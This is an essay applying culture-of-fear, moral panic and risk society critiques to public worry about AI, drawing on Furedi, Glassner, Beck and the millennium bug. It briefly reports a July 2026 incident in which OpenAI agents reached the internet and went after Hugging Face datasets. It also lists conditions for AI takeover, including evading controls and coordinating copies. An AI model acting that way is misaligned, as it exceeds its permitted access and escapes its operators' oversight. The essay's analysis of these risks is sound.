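# Culture of fear critiques of precaution, applied to worry about AI

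## What do "moral panic", "risk society" and "culture of fear" mean?

Culture of fear critiques are arguments that rich modern societies have become too fearful and too quick to take precautions. Most come from sociology and political science, and the best-known versions are by Frank Furedi, Barry Glassner and Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote mostly about crime, food, medicines and chemicals. Other writers have applied the same arguments to worry about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, when the heads of leading AI companies signed a public warning about human extinction.

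Worry about AI covers misuse, job loss, loss of control and extinction. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance to break into computers or design weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. Extinction, the death of all human beings, is usually presented as the most extreme result of misuse or loss of control. The evidence for these worries differs enormously, so a critique that works against one may fail against another. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports more than 100,000 job cuts in the United States in 2026 that employers attributed to AI, whereas nobody can have a record of human extinction.

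Much also depends on what sort of thing one takes the worry to be, and sociologists have offered rival descriptions.

### Moral panic

A moral panic is a short-lived surge of alarm, out of proportion to the danger, about a group or practice that people cast as a threat to society's values. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of Britain's reaction to seaside scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) breaks Cohen's account into steps. First, a condition, episode or group comes to look like a threat. The mass media present it in a stereotyped way, editors, bishops and politicians take up the moral cause, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The authorities develop a way of coping or fall back on an old one. The apparent threat then disappears, fades from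 view or gets worse.

The group at the centre of a moral panic becomes what Cohen called a folk devil, a stock figure onto which a society can project its anxieties. The reaction may also reinforce itself. Cavanagh (2007), in *Taxonomies of anxiety*, recounts the sociologist Jock Young's example of marijuana smokers, in which indignant newspapers put pressure on the police, who arrest more smokers, and the higher arrest figures increase the alarm.

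In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist of five criteria:

- Concern: a heightened level of worry, visible in polls, press coverage or lobbying.
- Hostility: people treat some group as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: a good part of society agrees that the threat is real and that this group causes it.
- Disproportion: the worry exceeds what the objective harm would warrant.
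- Volatility: the worry flares up quickly and dies down quickly.

The American campaign over missing children in the 1980s, which Critcher describes using research by Joel Best, fits the list well. After the abduction and murder of a child in Florida in 1981, campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children disappeared every year. Polls found widespread concern, hostility focused on the stereotype of the psychopathic stranger, and two federal laws followed. Attention declined from 1985 as journalists attacked the numbers.

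Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote that the whole concept of moral panic "rests on disproportionality", so anyone who calls a fear a moral panic needs an independent measure of the danger. With missing children, one can count cases. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, warns that the extent of a social problem is always open to dispute, and that some of these disputes never end. He also thinks the checklist leaves out that people in a moral panic search their souls and treat the offending conduct as a symptom of wider decay. Garland notes, too, that the term has spread beyond sociology and become a common way to play down other people's worries. Cohen's own position was milder than this use suggests, since he held that a problem can be real and still provoke a massive overreaction.

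### Risk society

"Risk society" is the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's name for a modern society preoccupied with dangers that its own science and industry produce. His book of that title came out in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Earlier societies mostly feared outside dangers such as famine, flood and plague, whereas Beck was interested in the by-products of success, such as radioactive waste, chemical pollution and later genetic technology. Furedi (2002), in *Culture of Fear*, quotes Beck's contrast between Columbus, who took personal risks on his voyages, and nuclear fission, which endangers people who never chose the risk.

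Beck argued that the tools industrial societies built to deal with accidents don't work for these manufactured dangers. An insurer can price house fires by counting past fires and capping the payout. For reactor meltdowns, there are few past cases to count and no obvious cap on the loss, and the victims may live in another country or not have been born yet. The danger is therefore hard to calculate, insure or confine, and wealth protects people from it less than it protected them from hunger.

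The British sociologist Anthony Giddens holds a related view. He distinguishes between external risk, which comes from nature, and manufactured risk, which comes from the growth of human knowledge. He argues that more science does not simply reduce manufactured risk, because new knowledge brings new uncertainties.

*Botched Ebola Vaccine Trials in Ghana*, a study of media arguments over vaccine trials, distinguishes moral panics, which concern values under threat, from risk society concerns, which are about potentially irreversible catastrophe from technology or industry. Beck expected people in a risk society to scrutinize their own scientists and the bodies that are supposed to protect them. He saw that scrutiny as a response to a real change in the dangers.

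In 2001 the sociologist Sheldon Ungar claimed that the kind of worries Beck described do not fit the moral panic model. They have no fixed folk devil, because blame passes from one institution to the next, and they tend to start among the public rather than with the authorities. They also concern future harms that nobody can yet measure, so critics cannot show that the worry is disproportionate. Cavanagh replies that real episodes mix the two patterns. Whether Ungar's argument would show that worry about AI is not a moral panic is a separate question.

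### Culture of fear

Culture of fear critics agree with Beck that modern anxiety is lasting and general, but deny that the dangers explain it. A culture of fear is a society's persistent tendency to see change and uncertainty mainly as threats. On this view, an anxious public will find something to fear, and if one scare collapses, another will replace it.

Furedi, a British sociologist, argues that Western societies have lost confidence in people's ability to manage change, and so treat each new problem as a matter of survival. Glassner, an American sociologist, argued in his own *The Culture of Fear* (1999) that Americans fear the wrong things because journalists, politicians and campaigners play up rare and dramatic dangers, while larger ones such as poverty get little attention. Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued that precaution backfires because a society that tries to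 prevent every danger in advance gives up the trial and error that makes it safer.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Glassner's argument depends on some fears being justified, since a fear is only misdirected if there is something better to be afraid of. Wildavsky's argument is more about rules than feelings, so it would apply even to a regulator who felt no fear. Furedi's argument is the broadest, and it competes directly with Beck's.

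The idea of a culture of fear is also hard to test. In *Culture of Fear*, Furedi counts uses of the phrase "at risk" in British newspapers and finds 2,037 in 1994 and 18,003 in 2000. But people can pick up a phrase without becoming more frightened. In a later essay for the online magazine spiked, *The only thing we have to fear is the ‘culture of fear’ itself*, Furedi accepts that the quantity of fear is difficult to measure, and he declines to conclude that people feel it more intensely than earlier generations did. He argues instead that fear has become a framework through which people interpret all sorts of experience.

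One of Furedi's own examples shows the limits of this kind of argument. He treated "economy-class syndrome", the idea that long flights cause blood clots, as a typical scare. A doctor at a hospital near Heathrow airport had counted 30 such deaths in three years and extrapolated to 2,000 across the country, and newspapers published the figure. The extrapolation was poor and the newspapers exaggerated the risk, but the risk was real. In 2007 the World Health Organization reported that journeys of four hours or more roughly double the risk of clots, from a low base.

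### The precautionary principle

In practice, these critics often oppose the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Some of these rules are much stronger than others.

A weak form of the precautionary principle appears as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Governments still have to weigh the costs and choose which measure to take.

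The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to the innovator, who must show that a new thing is safe before anyone may use it. Applied to AI, the weak form would support a government that required safety tests for a system that had not yet hurt anybody. The strong form would keep the system off the market until its developer had shown it to be harmless, which may be impossible for a general-purpose technology.

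Wildavsky mainly criticized the strong form of precaution, which he called "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything new until someone has shown it to be harmless. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, Furedi objects more broadly to the habit of acting on what people do not yet know. He argues that this habit encourages possibilistic thinking, which means judging a danger by the worst that could happen instead of by how likely it is.

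### One statement, three readings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. The statement contains no probability, date, account of how extinction would happen, or particular policy. Leaving these out helped a wide range of people to sign it, but also left it open to many interpretations.

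Someone who calls the statement part of a moral panic is claiming that it belongs to a burst of alarm that exceeds the danger and will pass. Such alarm has some precedent. *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis* (2024) traces public unease about computers to the unveiling of ENIAC, an early electronic machine, in 1946, though it describes the recent concern as different in quantity from earlier moral panics about technology. Luccioni and LaCroix call the warnings of AI catastrophe a moral panic, but one that differs from Cohen's model in two ways. The people who sound the alarm run and finance the AI companies, whereas Cohen's campaigners stood outside the thing they condemned. The folk devil is an imagined, superhuman version of commercial software, whereas Cohen's was a marginal group of people.

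Those are large departures. Hostility towards a group is one of the five criteria, and it is hard to see whom the signatories wanted the public to hate. Volatility also looks doubtful, because Luccioni and LaCroix were still describing an increasing panic three years later, although much of the resistance they document is about data centres and jobs rather than extinction. That leaves disproportion, which a critic could establish only with an estimate of the danger to compare with the alarm. The statement contains no such estimate, and calling it a panic does not provide one.

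In Beck's terms, by contrast, the signatories are people inside science and industry who report a danger that their own work may produce. Extinction is the most extreme case of a loss that nobody can insure or confine, and the comparison with nuclear war puts AI among the hazards Beck had in mind. On this reading, the worry is a reasonable response to a new kind of technology and should last as long as the technology does. However, the statement does not fit neatly with the type of alarm Ungar described. He expected such alarms to start with the public and be directed at powerful institutions, but here chief executives of powerful institutions raised the alarm themselves. A danger can also be manufactured and incalculable without being large.

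*The problem with AI apocalypticism*, an article by Lewis that spiked published in the week of the statement, offers a culture of fear reading of worry about AI. The argument is Lewis's own but resembles Furedi's. He holds that the dystopian view of AI "has little to do with the technology itself" and comes from an elite that has stopped believing in human agency, and so sees machines as actors and people as passive objects. As evidence, he contrasts today's experts with Vasily Grossman, who had seen the Eastern Front in the Second World War but could still imagine, in his novel *Life and Fate*, a thinking machine that would compose music and feel pity for a sick puppy. The experts live in far more comfortable circumstances but imagine a machine that turns on its makers.

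One novelist is weak evidence for the mood of an age, and Lewis himself mentions an exception, Karel Čapek's 1920 play in which robots wipe out humanity. Much of his article is about the technology instead. Lewis argues that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, regurgitates language without understanding it, and he dismisses the idea that such assistants are a short step from independent agency. His argument depends on these claims, because if the experts were right about the machines, there would be no excess of fear for the culture to explain. But claims about machines can go out of date. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI got onto the internet and went after datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix, who are as dismissive as Lewis of talk of "rogue" AI, attribute the incident to OpenAI's security failures.

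## Why does Furedi think safe societies fear the unknown, and does his argument fit AI?

Lewis's complaint that experts have lost faith in human agency is a short version of an argument Furedi made at length in 2009. Furedi's article is about terrorism and the millennium bug, a date fault in old computer programs, and doesn't mention AI. He tries to explain why fear sometimes doesn't match danger. People in Western countries experience less pain, disease, poverty and death than their ancestors did. Yet, as the psychiatrist Simon Wessely noted, they complain of more symptoms and rate their health as worse than people did 40 or even 80 years ago. Elderly women worry about crime far more than young men do, although young men are much more often its victims. Furedi looks for the source of fear in how a society thinks about the future.

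### From the unknown to the worst case

Furedi traces the fear of the unknown to a loss of confidence in knowledge. In his account, science once had authority because it turned uncertainty into risks that people could calculate. He thinks that the failure of communism in the Soviet Union and China, disappointment with the welfare state and a wider disenchantment with the Enlightenment have made people doubt that anyone can understand a society well enough to steer it. They still want research, but mainly to protect them from harm, and they want it to go no faster than public opinion allows.

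Furedi also argues that Western societies have lost a shared sense of why things happen. After an accident, people ask whether God, nature or human error was to blame, and a society with common beliefs has ready answers. Without that consensus, people dispute every claim about what caused a bad outcome, rumour and mistrust spread, and disasters start to look random.

When people cannot trace causes, they can easily go from thinking the future is unknown to thinking it is unknowable. The difference matters to Furedi because people can investigate an unknown future but can only dread an unknowable one. His main example is Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary who warned in 2002 of "unknown unknowns". Furedi finds the same attitude in a British parliamentary report on the London bombings of July 2005, which has a section headed "Reassessing 'the Unknown'".

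Furedi argues that once people believe nobody can work out how likely a danger is, they turn to possibilistic thinking, which asks only what could go wrong, and anything could. Even Lee Clarke, an American sociologist who recommends worst-case thinking, calls it possibilistic and accepts that it departs from the modern approach to risk. Furedi objects that "what can possibly go wrong is equated with what is likely to happen".

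When a threat seems both enormous and unknowable, people feel they must act at once. Bill Durodié, whom Furedi quotes, sums up this attitude as "act now, find the evidence later". In 2002 President George W. Bush said that America could not wait for final proof of the threat from Iraq. Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said that people who smell smoke don't wait for the house to burn down. Furedi takes this pairing from Jessica Stern and Jonathan Wiener, and uses it to argue that precaution often isn't cautious, since the reasoning environmentalists use to restrict a chemical can also lead to war. Iraq is his best case because the invaders found no stockpiles of the weapons used to justify the war, and Stern judged that the precautionary approach had made the world more dangerous.

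In *Culture of Fear* (1997), Furedi argued that safety had become a value in its own right. In *How Fear Works* (2018), he put more weight on morality. He argued that as adults lost confidence in shared moral rules, they turned to fear and safety for guidance and raised children to think of themselves as fragile.

All this is plausible, but Furedi supports it mostly with quotations, which can't show which change caused which. People may have learned to distrust experts from experience. In 1990 British ministers assured the public that beef was safe to eat, but in 1996 the government announced that BSE, a fatal cattle disease, had probably spread to humans, which gave people a reason to trust official science less.

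The puzzle of why safe societies are fearful also proves less than Furedi thinks. Long lives and falling death rates show that a society has coped well with old dangers, but they are no guide to new ones. Americans in 1946 were healthier than their grandparents had been, but they still had good reason to worry about nuclear weapons.

### Beck as a symptom

Beck gave a similar account of modern anxiety, but he thought the anxiety was justified. Furedi quotes Beck's remark that the "sources of danger are no longer ignorance but knowledge". He also quotes a 2003 article in which Beck lists atomic energy, genetic technology, nanotechnology and computer science as sources of "unforeseeable, uncontrollable, indeed even incommunicable consequences".

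Furedi thinks a sociologist who writes like Beck is taking part in the culture of fear. Beck set out to explain why people feel that events are beyond their control, and then told them they were right. Furedi goes further and detects an "implicit preference of ignorance over knowledge", which he compares to the nineteenth-century conservative defence of prejudice.

That accusation seems unfair to methodical readers of Beck, since they can point out that nuclear physics made nuclear weapons possible without wishing that physicists had stayed ignorant. Anyone who disputes Beck's claim that some harms are hard to calculate has to show how to calculate them. Furedi writes that people can calculate and manage probabilities, but he doesn't calculate one for any of the hazards on Beck's list.

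He also contrasts today's dread with the curiosity of the European sailors who set out for unknown parts of the world and the astronauts of the 1960s. But the sailors and astronauts volunteered, which was Beck's point about Columbus. People who live downwind of a reactor may be just as curious and still object that nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk.

Furedi is more convincing when he writes about the effects of Beck's language. People need to understand a threat before they can deal with it. If experts keep announcing that a danger is beyond understanding, the public will feel helpless and be worse at protecting itself. This could be true even if Beck was right about the hazards, so Furedi can't use it to show that Beck was wrong about them. If he counts every sociologist who thinks a danger is real as a further symptom of fear, he never addresses the danger itself.

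### The millennium bug

The longest example in Furedi's article, apart from terrorism, is the millennium bug. Many older programs stored the year as two digits to save memory, so 1999 was 99. When 2000 began, the year would roll over to 00, which a program might treat as 1900. A pension system could then calculate that a woman born in 1935 was minus 35 years old.

Furedi collects predictions of what would follow:

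- Edward Yardeni, a Wall Street economist, claimed that the bug could cause a famine in the United States, because American farming relied so heavily on computer networks.
- Douglass Carmichael, a Pentagon consultant, said that in the worst case nobody could rule out a social collapse like those in Rwanda and Bosnia.
- The Gartner group, a business consultancy, predicted that 30 per cent of companies worldwide would have some critical software failure. Other consultancies put the damage in the trillions of dollars.
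- Tim LaHaye, a retired minister, warned of a financial meltdown that would make it possible for the Antichrist to set up a one-world economic system.

Lloyd's of London announced it would not insure any ship without a certificate of compliance. By Furedi's account, dealing with the bug cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. Consultants earned a good deal of this, but he also cites the industry commentator Larry Seltzer, who believed many experienced people with no financial interest thought the problem was real.

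Very little went wrong when the year 2000 arrived. Furedi concludes that "precautionary delusions" can be colossally expensive, and that precautionary thinking mainly turned a technical problem into an apocalyptic one. He never considers the obvious reply that little failed because programmers had spent years repairing the code. The lack of failures after those repairs doesn't show that the original code was safe.

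The bug did cause harm where people missed it. In Sheffield, a hospital computer mishandled the date and miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received incorrect results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. This was much less serious than famine, but the repairs were meant to prevent failures like it.

Comparing countries that spent a lot with countries that spent little is one way to test the reply. Italy and Russia did much less than the United States and Britain, and they also avoided disaster. This is good evidence that some of the money was wasted, but it isn't evidence that most of it was, partly because Russia depended less on computers than America did. Low-spending countries also benefited from the high spenders' work, since countries that started late could copy other people's methods and many of their companies ran software that foreign suppliers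 had already repaired.

Comparisons between firms have a similar problem. Many small businesses waited to see what broke and fixed it in January. This was sensible for a shop with a faulty invoicing program, but might not have been for a bank or an electricity grid. At most, the shops' good luck shows that checking every machine was excessive. The repair work would provide better evidence, because engineers could set the clock forward on a copy of an unrepaired system and watch what happened. A full record of those tests would show how much trouble the repairs had prevented.

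The bug is also an odd example for Furedi to choose. Programmers knew what caused the fault, when it would occur and how to repair it, and they dealt with it by reading code line by line, which is far from an "enthronement of ignorance". Some experts at the time did call it an unknown unknown, and nobody could be sure how failures in connected systems would interact. Furedi also groups preachers who expected the Antichrist with Gartner, a consultancy that expected software failures at three companies in ten, but the absurdity of the preachers' predictions has no bearing on whether Gartner's was absurd.

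### From computer bugs to clever computers

Critics of AI alarm soon compared it to the millennium bug. An article in The Critic, written 23 years after the event, jokes that people have gone from fearing stupid computers to fearing ones "so clever the world will end", and that "the hysteria remains the same". But before 2000 a programmer could test a repair by changing a computer's clock, and nobody has a comparable test for whether a future AI system will obey its operators. The lack of a test makes AI fit Furedi's picture of an unknowable threat better than the bug did, but it also means nobody can assume that AI will turn out as well.

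Furedi has said little about AI himself. Most attempts to apply his argument to it come from writers who share his outlook. Almost eight years before ChatGPT's release, the technology writer James Woudhuysen answered a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking in spiked's *The robots are not taking over* (2014), arguing that AI promised to help people. The early date suggests that fear of AI comes partly from older ideas about machines, as a cultural explanation would predict. But it also means the critics had settled on their answer before the systems now in dispute existed.

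In a 2023 essay, Lewis accuses worried experts of technological determinism, the belief that technology alone decides how a society develops. He argues that inventions change the world only when people adopt them and adapt them to their needs, and that the experts have forgotten this.

The experts don't behave like people who have lost faith in human agency, though. The open letter that Lewis criticises, signed by Elon Musk and others in March 2023, called for a temporary halt to the training of AI systems. The signatories presumably thought a halt was possible. Lewis also complains about a rush to regulate AI, which would be strange for an elite that thinks humans have no control. Under Furedi's theory, people who feel helpless also clamour for action, which could explain this behaviour. But if both passivity and activism count as signs of helplessness, nothing the experts do could count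 against the theory.

Timandra Harkness (2023), a British broadcaster, argues that how close a chatbot seems to a person depends on what one thinks a person is. Someone who sees language as a way for minds to share meanings and purposes will find ChatGPT very unlike a human, because it has no purposes. Someone with a behaviourist view, on which minds emerge from patterns of behaviour that people control less than they think, will find the gap much smaller. Harkness compares a chatbot to a student who memorises the spellings of the 1,000 most common words in Ancient Greek and works out the grammar. The student might pass an exam without knowing what any of the answers meant.

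She adds that "our culture's taste for Armageddon" makes extinction an attractive subject, because a threat to everyone overrides disagreements about values and priorities. She also suspects that developers wanted to look responsible while governments were drafting rules.

Harkness heard the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton speak at a conference that week, and reports that he doubted whether subjective experience makes people significantly different from AI systems. This supports her diagnosis. But Lewis quotes Hinton as saying he was shaken to realise that biological and digital intelligence are "very different", and that the digital kind is probably much better. If that difference is why he fears AI, his fear doesn't obviously come from mistaking people for machines. Harkness may have explained why some people see a mind in a chatbot, but people can worry about what a system will do without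 thinking it has a mind.

Furedi's claim that people became fearful as knowledge lost its authority fits AI even less well, because much of the alarm about AI depends on the authority of scientists. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in autumn 2026, describes how Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the probability that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hinton, who has a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable" on television. The article criticises journalists for treating such people with "wide-eyed credulity" and assuming that those who build the technology must know best. Like Furedi, it offers a cultural explanation, blaming a long history of stories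 about intelligent machines, but it describes too much deference to experts rather than too little.

Hubinger's number also fits poorly with the charge of possibilistic thinking, because he did say how likely he thought the worst case was. He can't have calculated the figure by counting past extinctions, though, and a made-up probability can be worse than none if it makes a guess look like a measurement. Furedi's choice between calculating a risk and imagining the worst leaves no obvious place for an informed guess, which is what most estimates about new technologies are. This doesn't settle whether anyone should act on such a guess.

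The charge of possibilistic thinking doesn't depend on a theory of culture. Il Foglio's *Waiting for the AI Tartars* (2026) accepts that a highly capable system might not share human goals, then lists what else extinction would require. The system would need persistent objectives, access to money and infrastructure, and a way around its controls. It would also have to coordinate copies of itself and win out over competing humans and organisations. The article argues that however terrible the outcome, its severity doesn't tell us how likely these conditions are to be met. This is a better objection than Lewis's, because a reader can check each condition separately. It still leaves room for considerable worry, since an unmeasured probability may be high or low.

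### Can language models produce anything new?

Lewis took his argument further in a 2025 essay in *Five Critical Essays on AI*, which also includes essays by Williams, McCullagh and colleagues. He argues that modern societies no longer agree on whom to trust about what is true. He traces this "epistemic crisis" back at least to 1849, when the politician George Cornewall Lewis wrote that no one body of people was competent to judge every subject. AI appeals to governments and companies because it supplies answers that nobody has to agree on first. It lets officials justify decisions by their efficiency, without having to win a political argument.

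On this view, today's AI has no intelligence that could grow, so people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human intelligence, have misunderstood the technology. Lewis compares the prediction of superintelligence to "predicting that louder echoes will eventually learn to sing".

This comparison depends on Lewis's claim that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can only replay what people have already written. He infers this from the way they learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to generate more text. They "cannot produce new insights because they have no lived reality", he writes, and old data constrain their outputs "no matter how novel-seeming".

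Some of his fellow contributors have a higher opinion of AI's output. In the same collection by Williams and colleagues, Kevin McCullagh agrees that AI doesn't understand anything, but says it can give a designer hundreds of "divergent – and often crazy – options" in seconds. Patrik Schumacher, of Zaha Hadid Architects, credits image generators with "rather novel compositions". Harkness is as sure as Lewis that chatbots understand nothing, but acknowledged in 2023 that they could produce "new material".

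Mathematics is a better test than design, because a proof is either right or wrong and specialists can usually find out whether anyone has proved the result before, while people can argue forever about whether a building is original. In December 2023, more than a year before Lewis published his second essay, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in the journal *Nature* that a system called FunSearch had improved on the best known answer to the eight-dimensional version of the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a grid without any three of them forming a line. The record had been 496 points, and FunSearch found an arrangement of 512. A language model wrote candidate programs, and a separate program scored them. People chose the problem and built the scorer, but the arrangement of 512 points was not in any text that the model could have repeated.

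Later results are more impressive, and some are harder to assess. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. By September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. The score shows that a model can solve problems that nearly all earlier models could not, but it doesn't amount to a discovery, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

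On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. If even a few are both correct and original, Lewis's claim about new insights is wrong by a wide margin, but most still need to be checked. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that allows a computer to check every step. Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, so mathematicians still have to judge whether that statement matches the manuscript's claim and whether the result is new. OpenAI itself warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to the technology news site The Next Web.

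Lewis could fall back on the phrase "novel-seeming" and say that even a correct new theorem would be an echo, because the machine has no idea what it has proved. He may well be right, but then "echo" no longer means repetition, and his claim wouldn't show anything about what the machine can do. An intruder in a power station's computers poses the same problem for the operators whether or not it has an inner life. The OpenAI agents that went after datasets on Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need an inner life to do so.

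None of this shows that AI is likely to kill anybody. A system proving a theorem needs no money or access to a power grid, and no opponent is trying to switch it off. Most of the items on Il Foglio's list have nothing to do with mathematics. A system could be better than every living mathematician and still stop whenever its operator told it to. Mathematical ability matters here because it removes one reason for dismissing the danger, the claim that machines can't do anything new. Whether they would do something harmful depends on their goals, their access and the quality of the controls.

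The cultural diagnosis needs a premise of this kind. Even if Lewis is right about why the elites fear AI, they might have good reason to fear it, just as a hypochondriac might really be ill. He could replace the echo with a different premise, such as that companies will be able to control very capable systems. That could turn out to be true, but the evidence would have to come from engineers who test the controls, and a critic of elite culture has no special insight into the results.

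### Fatalism about AI

Furedi's side has a better argument that doesn't depend on what language models can do. Furedi warned in 2009 that worst-case thinking encourages a "fatalistic consciousness of the future", in which people see the future as fixed whatever they do now. If he is right, talk of unstoppable AI could make AI harder to govern.

Lewis made this point in 2023, drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt. Arendt wrote that the trouble with behaviourist theories was that they could become true, because a bureaucratic society might reduce people to the passive creatures the theories described. Lewis thinks stories about all-powerful machines could become true in the same way. In his essay for Williams and colleagues, he calls the belief in superintelligence "a form of secular fatalism", because people who accept that machines are destined to overtake them give up responsibility for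 shaping the world.

A government that regards superintelligence as certain has little reason to ask whether anyone should build it. It will ask which country will build it first, or how to compensate the people who lose their jobs. A company can tell itself that if it holds back, a rival will just build it first. Austin Williams, who edited the collection, points out that Sam Altman worried aloud that OpenAI's technology could end human civilisation, then released a more powerful version anyway.

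People with no connection to Furedi have made similar criticisms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) uses the same phrase as Lewis, "technological determinism", to describe how leading proponents of AI treat superintelligence as inevitable. Its example is Altman's statement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argued in an interview with the Carnegie Council that AI reflects deliberate human decisions about what to build and who benefits. Prospect likewise objects to describing technical progress as practically a law of nature.

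All of them are attacking the belief that AI is inevitable, which is different from the fear of it. An optimist who is certain that superintelligence will arrive and cure every disease is as much a fatalist as someone who is certain that it will arrive and kill everyone. A person who is terrified of AI and wants to ban it isn't a fatalist, and frightened people often act. Prospect describes "political scrambling" after Coxon's resignation, which would be surprising if alarm had left politicians feeling powerless. A survey could investigate how far fatalism weakens support for controls by comparing people who are equally worried about AI but disagree about whether anyone can stop it.

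If people decide which technologies to develop, they can also decide to leave one alone, or to wait until they understand it better. Lewis may not like this conclusion, since his 2023 essay objects to the experts' efforts to "constrain and legislate against" AI. A parliament that voted to delay a new AI system might be making a mistake, but it would be using the agency that Lewis wants people to believe in.

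## Who gains from fear of AI, and does it hide other harms?

Furedi and Lewis explain fear by what a society has stopped believing in, while Glassner argues that people are afraid because somebody profits from their fear. He wrote in *The Culture of Fear* that "immense power and money" await those who can "tap into our moral insecurities". New Savanna's *We Live in a Culture of Fear* (2016) reproduces the passage.

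He names many profiteers, including television news broadcasters seeking viewers, politicians seeking votes, advocacy groups seeking donations and lawyers seeking class actions. In an interview with the website BuzzFlash, he added companies that market antibacterial soap and estate agents who sell houses in gated communities. According to the Los Angeles Times column *When Good People Fear the Wrong Things*, the dangers he thought Americans should fear instead included bad schools, poor housing, too many guns and too little medical care.

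### Murder on the street and on television

Glassner's best-known evidence contrasts crime with crime reporting. According to the figures in that column, the American murder rate fell by 20 per cent between 1990 and 1997, while the murders shown on network news rose by more than 600 per cent. The figures probably come from the Center for Media and Public Affairs, a Washington research group. According to Democracy Now!'s *TV News* (1997), the group examined more than 90,000 stories from the evening newscasts of ABC, CBS and NBC between 1990 and 1996.

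News coverage of crime rose steeply while homicides fell, but the size of the rise depends on the years and stories counted. The Los Angeles Times' *Juvenile Crime Is Decreasing* cites the group's figure for 1992 to 1996, when homicide coverage rose by 721 per cent and the homicide rate fell by 20 per cent. A later Los Angeles Times article (1999) gives a 336 per cent rise in crime stories from 1990 to 1995, against a 13 per cent fall in homicides. That count excludes the O. J. Simpson case, which filled the news for much of 1994 and 1995.

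Showing that the broadcasts made people afraid is harder. Phillips (2003), in *Stay in for the news and you'll never go back out*, cites an ABC survey from 2000 in which 80 per cent of Americans called the crime problem bad or very bad. Of those, 82 per cent said they got that impression from the news, not from personal experience. People aren't always good judges of where their opinions come from, but few could have learned the national murder rate from personal experience.

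Glassner also described how reporters turn rare events into scares by treating isolated incidents as trends, replacing statistics with moving anecdotes, and quoting people with thin credentials. He told Phillips that the experts journalists quoted most on road rage and internet addiction were far from the leaders of their fields. The point about credentials doesn't apply to worry about AI, since Hinton and many others who voice it are among the most accomplished people in the field.

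His comparisons work best for dangers that stay much the same from year to year. He told BuzzFlash that 42,900 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents in 2001, while terrorists killed 3,547 people worldwide. A parent deciding whether to buy a car seat or duct tape should pay attention to those numbers. They are less useful to a government trying to judge whether terrorists will get a deadlier weapon. Last year's deaths from AI are likewise a poor guide to what next year's systems can do.

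Glassner's own numbers need checking too. He wrote that women in their forties believe they have a 1 in 10 chance of dying of breast cancer, when "their real lifetime odds are more like 1 in 250". But the Dartmouth study he was using asked women about their risk over the next ten years. An American woman's lifetime chance of dying of breast cancer is closer to 1 in 40. Glassner was right that the women greatly overestimated their risk, but he understated their lifetime risk about sixfold.

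### Interests and distraction

Glassner makes two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that certain people spread a fear because they gain from it. The second is that the fear uses up attention and money that a worse problem needs. Either can be true without the other. A company could profit from a fear that harmed no other cause, and a sincere campaigner could draw money away from something more urgent.

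Glassner used counts of news coverage to argue that fear distracts people from other harms. A review of his book from the Center for Inquiry (2000) highlights a study of network news reports about children, in which 48 per cent of reports concerned crime and violence and only 4 per cent fell into a category that included children's health. He also cited an Emory University study, which found that causes of death tended to receive less coverage the more people they killed. Heart disease killed the most people, but homicide and illegal drugs received more coverage.

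He used the stage magic term "misdirection" to explain why politicians like this arrangement. A magician makes the audience look at his left hand while his right hand gets rid of the coin. Similarly, a politician with no plan for health insurance can talk about kidnappers instead, since nobody will defend them.

### Glassner's argument applied to AI

Glassner's revised edition of *The Culture of Fear* (2018) came out four years before ChatGPT, and he doesn't seem to have applied his argument to AI since then. Other writers have made similar arguments, usually without mentioning him.

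In *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence*, the British writer Malik (2018) responded to a report by 26 researchers on how criminals and governments might misuse AI. In one of the report's scenarios, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into Germany's finance ministry and uses facial recognition to find the minister. Malik replied that if a robot could get explosives into the building, a person could too, so the ministry's real problem was its security. He thought people obsessed with AI threats would overlook the dangers of the proposed solutions, which included more state surveillance and rules that would limit some research to a select few.

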